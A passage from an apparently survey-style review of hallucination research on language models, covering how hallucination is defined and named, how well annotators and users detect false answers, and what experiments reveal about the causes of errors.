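The audit defines plausibility as the degree to which text appears "factually incorrect or unbelievable", the opposite of the usual meaning, and describes fluency as incorrect syntax. These may be wording mistakes, but they make it hard to know exactly what the 31 combinations contain.

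A more recent audit used fewer categories. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, read 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title and all about text. They sorted the definitions into four groups:

| What counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confidently the model states it | 36 | 40% |
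| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Kim and colleagues favour the narrower definition in the second row. They argue that plausible wording is no longer a useful criterion because modern models almost always write fluently. They use confidence instead, because a wrong answer stated without reservation gives the reader no reason to check it. They exclude abstentions and hedged answers, such as "I am not sure but maybe", because these express uncertainty. An answer counts as confident if its wording expresses no uncertainty, whatever the model's internal states might show.

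They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about this proposal. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work. When asked what matters most for sorting hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 chose where the error originates, such as in the training data or while the model writes the answer. Few chose the type of task. The sample is small, and authors who answer a survey about definitions may care about them more than other authors do. Still, the respondents favored criteria other than an error's relation to a source, which is the basis of the scheme most of them inherited.

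Kim and colleagues' audit is careful, but some papers do not fit its four groups. It lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although *HalluLens* centrally argues that a factual error need not be a hallucination. None of the groups covers a definition based on training data. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough picture of a divided field.

### Should the word be replaced?

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination" itself. *Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2024 audit, gives three reasons. A language model has no senses, so it can't perceive things that aren't there. The metaphor links a software fault to mental illness at a time when doctors and patients are trying to reduce the stigma of psychiatric symptoms. The word also already has a precise meaning in medicine, where clinicians increasingly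 use language models, so it could be misunderstood.

The same group asked 171 researchers and practitioners whether they preferred another term. About 54% preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative. The most popular replacement was "fabrication". One academic explained that "hallucination" makes an AI sound human, as though it had senses that could deceive it.

Fewer than half of respondents chose "fabrication", but the exact share is unclear. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues write that 40.46% chose it "among the remaining responses", which would be about 18% of everyone who answered. Kim and colleagues cite the figure as 40.46% of researchers, without that qualification.

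Another respondent noted that "fabrication" implies intent. A language model has no intent to fabricate, at least in the ordinary cases these papers discuss. The word also doesn't fit some errors in which nothing is made up, such as a summary that swaps two teams' scores when both numbers are in the source.

This is why a few respondents preferred "confabulation", which doesn't imply that the model sees or hears anything. Millidge also recommended the term in 2023. In psychiatry and neurology, it means producing false memories or accounts without intending to deceive, often to fill a gap in memory. It describes the Storyhouse answer well, and *HalluLens* uses "confabulating" for that answer.

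"Confabulation" is still open to the other complaints, though. It is also a clinical symptom, which doctors associate with brain damage, so the word could stigmatise people who confabulate just as "hallucination" could stigmatise people who hallucinate. A gap in memory is also a poor explanation for a summary that contradicts the article the model was given. Kim and colleagues make a related point, that the clinical term covers only errors due to missing or inaccessible knowledge. They keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that persist when they rephrase the question. AI researchers therefore already use "confabulation" in at least two ways, as a synonym for hallucination and as the name of a subtype.

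The main argument for keeping the old word is that people already use it. Liu and colleagues consider an attempt to ban or replace it "unrealistic". Ji and colleagues' comparison with perception offers a more positive reason, because hallucinated text, like a perceptual hallucination, is hard to tell from the real thing. On that view, the metaphor describes how convincing the error is and doesn't imply that the model has senses. This defence doesn't address the complaint about stigma, which nobody in these papers has really answered.

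About 12% of respondents to the 2024 survey saw some value in hallucination, for example in writing stories. Replacing the term with one that only means error would lose this positive sense. Another respondent suggested using "inconsistency" when a model departs from its instructions or context and keeping "hallucination" for factual errors. Giving these failures different names would help more than renaming the whole category, which would not settle the disputes over the Tokyo answer and the added year.

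### One definition or several?

Kim and colleagues want the field to adopt a single strict definition, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call for standard ones. Liu and colleagues present their definition as unified, but it leaves evaluators to specify the reference world, the information the model could see and the rule for conflicts. Two evaluators can specify these differently and disagree about every output in the table above while using the same definition.

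Liu and colleagues discuss the objection that unification is unnecessary because engineers working on summaries, trivia questions and software agents already have their own measures and remedies. They reply that a common structure helps predict which remedy will work where. For example, retrieving documents should help when the reference world consists of written facts, but much less when it is the changing state of a program. This is plausible, but an engineer could reach the same conclusion without a general theory of hallucination, and the paper supports it with earlier work in each field rather than a direct comparison.

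Several stated definitions are probably better than one, because what should count as an error depends on how the output will be used. A doctor who asks for a summary of a consultation wants to know what the patient said, even if the patient got the name of a drug wrong, since a silent correction could hide a dangerous misunderstanding. The summary should therefore be judged against its source. Someone who asks a chatbot about the same drug wants the correct name, so that answer should be judged against the facts.

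At a minimum, a paper should name the reference and its date, and say whether true additions, unverifiable claims, hedged answers and abstentions count. Most of the conflicts in the table disappear once these choices are explicit, because the schemes are measuring different things. Liu and colleagues ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". If the reduction came from making a summariser stick to its source, the summaries may also repeat more of the source's mistakes, and a factuality test could show no improvement or even a decline.

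## How well do annotators and users recognise hallucinations?

In research, annotators decide whether a sentence meets the chosen definition of hallucination, while in everyday use the user decides, if anyone does. Annotators agree fairly well on clear hallucinations and much less on borderline ones. In experiments, users missed many false answers, especially when the false detail was small.

### Agreement beyond chance

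Two annotators can agree on most labels without being good at finding hallucinations. Suppose each reads the same 100 summaries and marks 10 as hallucinated, but only 4 of these are the same. Each has then accepted 6 summaries that the other marked. They still agree on 88% of the summaries, because they both marked those 4 and both accepted 84 others.

Most of that agreement comes from the rarity of the label. If each had marked 10 summaries at random, both would have marked about 1% and both would have accepted about 81%, so they would have agreed on 82% anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18% they achieved:

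$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.33$$

If each annotator had marked 50 summaries and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Krippendorff's alpha, which some of the studies below use, gives almost the same values in both examples.

Neither coefficient shows whether the labels are right. Two annotators who miss the same convincing error agree perfectly about it.

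### What 64 evaluations reported

Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged text for hallucinations. They found 731 papers that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation, checked the 150 that used these terms most, and kept 61, which contained 64 evaluations. Almost half of the evaluations concerned summarisation.

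In 28 evaluations, annotators sorted outputs into categories, such as hallucinated or not. In 14 they rated outputs on a scale, in 12 they marked the hallucinated words, and in 5 they compared outputs. Annotators mostly checked the output against its source, and only 7 papers used outside knowledge. For 11 papers, the reviewers couldn't tell what the annotators were supposed to check against, and one paper defined a good score as "no stuff that is not factual".

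Students and crowd workers did most of the labelling, followed by experts. Either 12 or 14 of the evaluations don't identify the annotators, depending on which of the review's own counts one uses. Other details were missing more often:

- Only 22 evaluations described any quality control, such as a pilot study or training.
- 37 didn't report what the annotators were paid.
- 27 gave no figure for annotator agreement.
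- 18 didn't include the guidelines, and only six showed examples of the kind annotators would need.

Of the 37 evaluations with an agreement figure, Schmidtová and colleagues classed 20 as high, 15 as medium and only 2 as low. They suspect that some researchers left out poor agreement figures, perhaps because peer reviewers treat low agreement as grounds for rejection. If so, published figures are higher than researchers typically get. Schmidtová and colleagues didn't measure agreement on their own labels for the papers either, because the reading took so long, but two of them rechecked every label.

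Some researchers now use another language model as the judge. The review counted one hallucination paper that did so in 2023 and 40 in 2024. This saves money, but people still have to check the judge's labels, at least on a new task.

### Borderline cases

Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 model-generated translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions for *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, a competition to build hallucination detectors. Five people labelled each output, answering yes or no to whether a reference text supported all the information in it. The researchers hired these annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required fluent English but no special expertise.

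The five annotators split three to two on about 30% of the outputs, so changing one vote would have reversed the majority label for those outputs. If they had chosen labels at random, they would have split this way 62.5% of the time, so they agreed much more than they would have by guessing. In one case, they disagreed about whether the word "cigarette" implies tobacco.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain many of these splits. The researchers reviewed 200 labels from ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a reason for every label. Some of the close votes might have become clearer with more annotators per item.

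Close votes also limit what a detector's score can show. The best entries in the competition's two tracks labelled 84.7% and 81.3% of the outputs correctly. A detector that got every clearer case right and guessed on the three-to-two splits would score about 85%. Much of any improvement above 85% would come from predicting how a divided panel happened to vote.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave annotators separate labels for doubtful cases. They collected 660 summaries by ten models, choosing passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. Annotators could mark part of a summary as "unwanted", meaning a clear and unwelcome hallucination, "benign", meaning unsupported but acceptable because it is true or follows from common sense, or "questionable", meaning the answer might depend on whom you ask.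 A summary with none of these labels was "consistent".

| Labels compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent against unwanted | 0.75 |
| Consistent or benign against unwanted | 0.68 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, and unwanted | 0.58 |

Even these figures probably overstate how well the specialists agreed independently. They worked alone in a first round, where agreement was sometimes as low as 0, then discussed their differences in a second round, which raised it considerably. They did not have to reach agreement, but one annotator could point out an error that another had missed.

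The doubtful labels can change a model's ranking. If only unwanted hallucinations count, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain one, and it ranks fourth of the ten models. If questionable and benign ones count too, the share is 84% and it ties for seventh. The dispute over true additions therefore affects how models compare. The percentages apply only to these deliberately difficult passages.

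### Which type of error, and where?

Annotators who agree that an answer is wrong may still disagree about what kind of error it contains and which words are at fault. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, tested this on 20,000 answers to questions about pictures, in four languages. Three annotators, mostly from a pool of European university students, examined each answer. They marked every unsupported passage and chose a type:

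- invention, for something that isn't in the picture
- mischaracterisation, for something that is there but described wrongly
- misread text
- a wrong count
- other

For one part of the dataset, the researchers used a model to preselect answers with a more even mix of errors. In that part, agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.46. Agreement on the type was 0.41, or 0.50 when all three annotators had found a hallucination. The 0.46 is not strictly comparable with the other two figures because it comes from a version of alpha that always sets chance agreement at 50%. That version would give 0.76 in both of the examples above.

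People most often confused invention with mischaracterisation, and the guidelines help explain why. A "red bus" is an invention if no bus is visible, but calling a van a "bus" is a mischaracterisation. If the picture shows a red van and the answer mentions a red bus, an annotator could defend either label.

These two types closely resemble extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination as Maynez and colleagues first defined them, so one of the field's oldest distinctions is hard to apply, at least to pictures. Rawte and colleagues' graduate students agreed much more closely, but their categories covered concrete errors such as a wrong number or place.

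Annotators also differed over where an error begins and ends. The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of annotators by dividing the amount of text both had marked by the amount either had marked. In the preselected answers, the overlap averaged 42%, or 31% if the error type also had to match. In one case, a model answered in French that a black sheep was grazing and cited its lowered head as evidence. All three annotators called this an invention, but one marked the whole answer, another two long passages and the third four shorter ones.

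The dataset also includes 1,600 answers in which people had deliberately planted an error. Annotators agreed more on whether these answers contained a hallucination (0.57) than on whether randomly chosen model answers did (0.41). Yet they sometimes found nothing wrong in an answer with a planted error, even though they could see the picture and their task was to find errors.

### Do users notice false answers?

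Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, ran an experiment with 419 adults in the United States. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and had ChatGPT write three answers to each. One was true, one contained a subtle fabrication (a "minor" hallucination) and one contained an obvious fabrication (a "major" hallucination). In one set, a colour is given as white in the true answer, pale violet in the minor hallucination and neon green in the major one, which also claims that space agencies keep it secret.

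Each participant saw six answers of each kind and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half the participants also saw, beside every answer, a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The researchers counted a false answer as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

| | True answer | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
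| Mean rating without warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Mean rating with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Detected without warning | – | 25% | 48% |
| Detected with warning | – | 32% | 57% |

Participants detected 25% of the minor hallucinations, fewer than the 40% they would have detected by choosing ratings at random. They may not have believed all the ones they missed, because a rating of 3, "unsure", also counted as a miss. But they clicked "like" on 52% of the minor hallucinations, compared with 71% of the true answers, so they weren't merely undecided.

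The warning helped a little. Nahar and colleagues measured effect sizes with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.59 for the kind of answer, but only 0.012 for the warning's effect on minor hallucinations and 0.022 for its effect on major ones. The warning did not lower trust in true answers, which is encouraging because a general warning could make people suspicious of everything. It led participants to click "dislike" on more of the false answers but did not significantly reduce how often they liked or shared them. Developers can train models on such clicks, so a "like" for a false answer could reinforce the error.

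The experiment may underestimate the effect of a warning, because the researchers told all participants beforehand that the texts came from a machine and could include hallucinations. Even the group without the label therefore had some warning. ChatGPT also wrote the false answers on request, as part of a game, and its accidental errors may be easier or harder to spot.

### Confident wording and longer answers

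Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied errors that models had made without being asked to. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions. For each question, they read a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

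The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These explanations therefore did not convey much of the uncertainty in those probabilities.

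Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who ask about their own field would presumably do better.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how confident the model sounded (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants trusted an answer more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34.

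The extra length didn't help people judge the answers. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the evidence favoured no real difference by about four to one. Trust was higher with long explanations than with short ones, and the evidence favoured a real difference by 25 to one. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference.

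Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This simulated a chatbot whose wording reflects its confidence, though no participant used one. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one.

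### The System Hallucination Scale

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, argue that existing taxonomies classify the text and leave out its relation to the reader. A false claim that a user notices and ignores gets the same label as one the user acts on. They cite an experiment by Si and colleagues in which help from a language model improved people's fact-checking but made it worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

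The criticism is largely right. Rawte and colleagues separate persuasive from unconvincing responses to false prompts, and Kim and colleagues count only errors stated with confidence. But both groups infer persuasiveness or confidence from the text, without asking readers what they believed.

The scale, first posted in March 2026, is a questionnaire that a user fills in after talking to a chatbot. It has ten statements, one favourable and one unfavourable for each of five topics, and the user rates each from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (2). Each topic's score is the rating of the favourable statement minus that of the unfavourable one, divided by four, so it ranges from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). The table paraphrases the statements and gives the mean scores from the first validation study.

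| Topic | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The response was reliable | The model often produced false information | 0.34 |
| Sources | I could easily find and check the sources | The model often left out or invented sources | 0.18 |
| Logic | The reasoning was sound and backed by facts | Some steps were unfounded or illogical | 0.31 |
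| Deceptiveness | False information was easy to recognise | The model stated falsehoods in a confident, misleading way | 0.09 |
| Response to guidance | I could get more accurate answers by asking | The model ignored instructions and kept producing falsehoods | 0.29 |

For the validation, 47 trained students supervised 193 participants, none of whom worked professionally in AI. Each participant tried two of five commercial chatbots and completed one questionnaire for each, for a total of 386. Participants asked at least three questions whose answers they knew or could easily check, and at least three trick questions. One participant asked about the career of a fictional chemist and requested three quotations from journal articles criticising his work.

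Participants took about four minutes to complete the scale, and their answers to related statements were consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency rather than agreement between annotators, was 0.87. Participants agreed in 44% of the questionnaires that the chatbot had stated falsehoods confidently and misleadingly, but in only 23% that it had often produced false information. The trick questions were meant to provoke errors, so ordinary use would probably give better scores.

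The main gap is that nobody checked which of the chatbots' answers were false. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that users who can't detect an error will give a confidently wrong system a high score. They propose comparing the scale with expert fact-checks of at least 200 conversations, and would rename or restructure it if the correlation were below 0.2. Until someone does this, the scale measures readers' impressions but not how far they depart from the facts, which was the concern behind the criticism of the taxonomies.

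The wording of the deceptiveness topic is also a problem, because someone who noticed no false information cannot sensibly rate the statement that it was easy to recognise. The two ratings were consistent in 61% of questionnaires on this topic, compared with 74% for logic. Müller and colleagues attribute the lower consistency to the difficulty of the judgement, but the wording may be partly responsible.

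### What complaints leave out

Complaints come from people using a product for their own purposes, a situation none of these studies can reproduce. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected about 3 million reviews of 90 AI-powered mobile apps, written between 2022 and 2024. Keyword searches reduced these to about 20,000 that seemed to concern AI errors. An algorithm then ranked those reviews, and two researchers read 1,000 of them and confirmed 350 as reports of hallucination.

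The researchers put the prevalence of such reports at 1.75% (350 out of 20,000 reviews). This assumes that the 19,000 reviews they didn't read contained none, so it is a minimum for the filtered set. Like Borji's archive of ChatGPT failures, the reviews can't show how often hallucinations happen.

Among the confirmed reports, 38% concerned incorrect facts, 25% nonsensical or irrelevant output and 15% invented information. Hallucination reports were more negative than other reviews, partly because the ranking algorithm favoured reviews with negative wording and low star ratings. The paper describes the 1,000 reviews inconsistently, as both the top of the ranking and a random sample from each type of app.

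A larger problem with all complaints is that users have to notice an error before they can report it, so complaints undercount the most convincing errors. Massenon and colleagues' examples include a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England and a recipe with a spice called "solar-salt". If a recipe had instead given a plausible but wrong cooking time, the user would probably have left no review, or one that blamed the recipe.

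The detection rates from Nahar and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of the distortion. Suppose an app produces 10,000 major and 10,000 minor hallucinations, and users notice 48% of the major ones and 25% of the minor ones. If they report one in every hundred that they notice, the developer receives 48 complaints about major hallucinations and 25 about minor ones. About two thirds of the complaints would concern major hallucinations, even though both kinds were equally common. The real distortion is probably greater, because participants had to rate every answer for accuracy and ordinary users don't.

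### Conversations that users flagged

Developers have a more direct source of complaints, because users can flag an answer inside the chatbot. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026, it reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to The Verge (2026). It also reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. New models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT that August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

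A reduction of 37.3% could mean that inaccurate claims fell from 40 in every hundred to 25, or from 8 to 5. Neither example would show the rate in ordinary use, since the conversations were chosen because something had gone wrong in them. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI similarly warns that the error rates from its tests for disallowed content, which it also builds from difficult cases, don't represent average traffic.

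Testing on flagged conversations can also overstate how much a new model has improved. If the flagged errors came from the older model in the comparison, the test set contains questions that model got wrong. A new model with the same overall error rate would make some of its mistakes on other questions, so it would score better on this set. Even a real improvement may be limited to the kinds of error that users notice.

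Testing a representative sample of conversations avoids this problem. For disallowed content, OpenAI also took de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled those replies automatically. A similar test for hallucinations would need someone to check every factual claim in the replies, whether or not a user had complained. The checkers would need reference material and enough time to use it, since an error that fooled the user could easily fool them too.

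## How much can a model's answers reveal about the cause of an error?

A single wrong answer reveals little about its cause. Researchers learn more by changing something, such as the training data or the wording of the question, and checking whether the errors change too. Even the best of these tests can't prove that a model lacks a fact.

### Causes in the data and causes in the model

Ji and colleagues divided the causes of hallucination into two groups, faults in the training data and faults in training and decoding. Decoding is the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) still use much the same division in *Hallucinations in LLMs* and accept that one hallucination can have causes at several stages.

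The main fault in the data is that some training pairs have a target, the text the model learns to produce, with information missing from the source. WikiBio, for example, pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the first sentence of the article. According to a study that Ji and colleagues cite, 62% of these sentences contain information that isn't in the box. Such pairs can teach a model to add details, as the BBC introductions did. In casual conversation, the mismatch is partly deliberate because it keeps replies from being dull. Texts that appear many times in the training data also make a model more likely to repeat phrases from them.

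The data can't be the whole explanation, because models still hallucinate after training on pairs with very little mismatch. Ji and colleagues list several other faults:

- The model may represent the source badly, or draw on the wrong part of it and mix up two similar people.
- Many systems pick each word at random from the most probable few, which makes the text more varied but tends to go with more hallucination.
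- During training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words. In use, it has to continue from its own words, which may already be wrong, so errors can build up over a long text. Researchers call this exposure bias.
- The model may favour its parametric knowledge over the source.

This list shows what can cause hallucination, but not how much each cause contributes. It also predates the theories that models hallucinate because training and scoring reward guessing.

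### Do models pick up hallucinations from their training data?

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) measured both hallucination in chatbots and one supposed cause of it, unsupported statements in the training data. They examined three collections of human conversations that researchers use to train chatbots: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. The speakers had background passages to draw on. Two linguists compared 200 replies from each collection with the passages and marked anything unsupported.

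The researchers then trained three models on each collection and had the same linguists judge 200 of each model's replies. The models were GPT-2, a general language model; DoHA, which processes the passage and the conversation separately; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with extra signals that steer it towards objective, supported replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

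| Replies written by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (training data) | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

The human rates are so high partly because the definition is strict. Everything in a reply has to follow from the passage, so opinions and personal experiences count as hallucinations. These made up more than half of the hallucinations in the human replies. In one conversation, a speaker given a passage about surfing says "I absolutely love to surf". The person who wrote that may well love surfing, but a chatbot that learns from such replies can end up making the same claim falsely.

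Dziri and colleagues concluded that models amplify the hallucinations in their training data, with CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia as the only exception. GPT-2's results on the same dataset support this, since 66.0% of its replies were entirely hallucinated, compared with 19.7% of the human replies. The human replies more often mixed supported and unsupported material. The other increases are less convincing. With 200 replies in each group, a difference of up to about nine points could easily be chance, and four of the eight increases in the table are smaller than that.

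The size of the effect also depends on who judges the human replies. Crowd workers judged 4,000 of those in Wizard of Wikipedia and found hallucinations in 74.4%, compared with the linguists' 62.0%. Using the crowd workers' figure, GPT-2's increase shrinks from 19 points to 7, and DoHA's rate is lower than that of its training data. The linguists' figure is the fairer comparison because they also judged the models' replies, but it comes from a much smaller sample.

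The training data don't fully determine the rate, since all three models learned from the same conversations and CTRL's rate was lower, at 36.0%. However, another 42.0% of CTRL's replies followed entirely from the passage but didn't suit the conversation, usually because CTRL had copied a large part of the passage. Only 8.5% of the human replies had this fault.

Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might hallucinate more than the people they learn from, including exposure bias, random decoding and patterns learned in earlier training on internet text. They leave testing these explanations to later work.

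### What happens when the training data are corrected?

The next experiment was to correct the data and train again. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia so that the replies followed from the source passages. The workers changed 84.7% of the replies. In one example, they turned a speaker who loved to surf into a bot that says it can't surf and offers facts about surfers instead. In a check of 500 edited replies, 5.6% still contained a hallucination.

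The researchers trained a model called T5 on the original conversations and again on the edited ones. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of its replies after training on the originals and 23.2% after training on the edited set, even though the edited set was only about a third of the size. This is much better evidence of a cause than the earlier comparison, because the researchers changed the supposed cause themselves. Unsupported replies in the training data probably caused more than half of T5's hallucinations on this task.

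Faults in the original conversations don't account for all of T5's hallucinations. After training on the edited conversations, its hallucination rate was still 23.2%, about four times the rate in that data. T5 had also been trained on a large amount of web text before either set of conversations, so its parametric knowledge is one possible source of the rest. T5 didn't amplify the faults of the original data, since its rate after training on that data was 55.8%, below the 71.4% that crowd workers found in the conversations themselves for the same study. Whether amplification occurs therefore seems to depend on the model.

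The human ratings are a safer guide than the automatic classifier's more favourable results, which showed hallucinations falling from 46.5% of replies to 4.3%. Those figures would mean that the training data explained nearly all the hallucinations. The researchers had trained the classifier with the edited replies as examples of faithful text, however, so its results may partly reflect the style of those replies.

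Outsiders can't rerun the training of a commercial chatbot with better data. They can only change what they ask it.

### One wrong date with four possible causes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine. The chatbot has no document to consult and answers "2021", but the right year is 2019. At least four things could have gone wrong:

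| Cause | What would probably help |
|---|---|
| The training data mentioned the vaccine but never the year, so the model produced a plausible one | Supplying the fact |
| A website in the training data gave the year as 2021 | Correcting the data or supplying a better source |
| The weights hold the right year, but the question didn't bring it out | Rephrasing the question or letting the model reason first |
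| The user's question mentioned "the approval in 2021" and the model went along with it | Removing the false year |

The main taxonomies give all four cases the same label, such as "factual contradiction" in Huang and colleagues' scheme. Rawte and colleagues would separate the last case because its prompt contains a false year, whether or not that year caused the error. *HalluLens* would exclude the second case only if the evaluator knew that the website was in the training data.

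Asking the question again can help distinguish the four cases. If the model has learned the right year, a different wording may produce it, and if the user's false year caused the error, removing that year should help. The first two cases are harder to tell apart. A model that has learned 2021 from a website will probably keep answering 2021, while one that is guessing may give different years, though it can also give the same year every time. The causes can also combine, for instance when the training data contain both years and the wording of the question determines which one the model gives.

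Zheng and colleagues made an early attempt at this approach by giving GPT-3.5 hints and asking it follow-up questions. More recent tests use the approach much more systematically.

### The rephrasing test

Kim and colleagues, who define hallucination as a confident error, sort wrong answers by what happens when they repeat the question. Their test works like this:

1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, there is no hallucination to classify.
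2. If it is wrong, ask again using up to 30 paraphrases, several different instructions and five decoding settings. One setting always picks the most probable word, and the others allow varying amounts of randomness. The paraphrases must not contain hints.
3. If any attempt produces the right answer, call the error a semantic illusion.
4. If no attempt is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, label the question "expressed uncertainty", which doesn't count as a hallucination.
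5. If every attempt is confidently wrong, call the error a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with closed-book questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled the errors twice. The first time, all three instructions simply asked for a short answer. The second time, they added a fourth instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten paraphrases, the labels came out as follows:

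| Label | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The models gave the right answer at some point to more than 60% of the questions they got wrong, which nobody could have known from reading the original answers.

To check that the paraphrases weren't giving the answers away, the researchers compared how probable the right answer $A$ was after a paraphrase $V$ and after the original question $Q$:

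$$\Delta I=\log P(A\mid V)-\log P(A\mid Q)$$

A positive value would mean that the paraphrase made the right answer more likely. The values were centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases generally added little information.

The labels also predicted which errors other techniques could fix. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between several answers to the same question. When these seven methods flagged an error and tried to correct it, they succeeded with 29.5% of semantic illusions and 3.9% of confabulations. With the labels from the second round, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%.

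Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, much more than the other methods did. Like the other methods, though, they did better on semantic illusions, which is surprising if confabulations are the errors where the model lacks the knowledge. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often doesn't include the fact the model needs.

These results could look circular, because errors that disappear on a second attempt are bound to be easier to correct. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This answers the charge of strict circularity, but the labels may still measure a question's difficulty as much as the cause of the error. Semantic illusions may occur on easier questions, where almost any change has a fair chance of producing the right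 answer.

### What the labels depend on

An error's label depends on how many paraphrases of the question the researchers try. Another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because later answers don't cancel an earlier right one. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting can't reach. They found that the labels largely settle after about ten paraphrases, when agreement with the labels from all 30 reaches a kappa of about 0.8.

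More attempts also mean more chances to be right by luck. The typical semantic illusion was a question that Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the variants, and Llama on 13%. Suppose a model doesn't know a fact but has a 5% chance of guessing it each time. If its guesses are independent, it will be right at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time, and in 30 attempts 79% of the time:

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

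Real attempts aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. But one right answer is enough for the label "semantic illusion", so the label doesn't prove that the model knew the fact. Orgad and colleagues make better use of the same kind of evidence by sampling repeatedly and measuring how often the right answer appears.

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" matters even more. It cut confabulations from 36% to 4% without any change to the models, mostly by moving errors into the "expressed uncertainty" category. A single uncertain answer is enough to put a question there. A model could confidently give the wrong answer "2021" to the original question and to every paraphrase but one, and the question would still count as expressed uncertainty if the model was unsure on that one. Kim and colleagues would then not count the original answer as a hallucination, although it fits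 their definition of one.

This weakens their criticism of detection methods for giving higher hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty than to real hallucinations. The methods were run on only the original question, and few questions drew any expression of uncertainty without the invitation. So under the second set of labels, most of the answers that the methods supposedly scored too high must have been confidently wrong.

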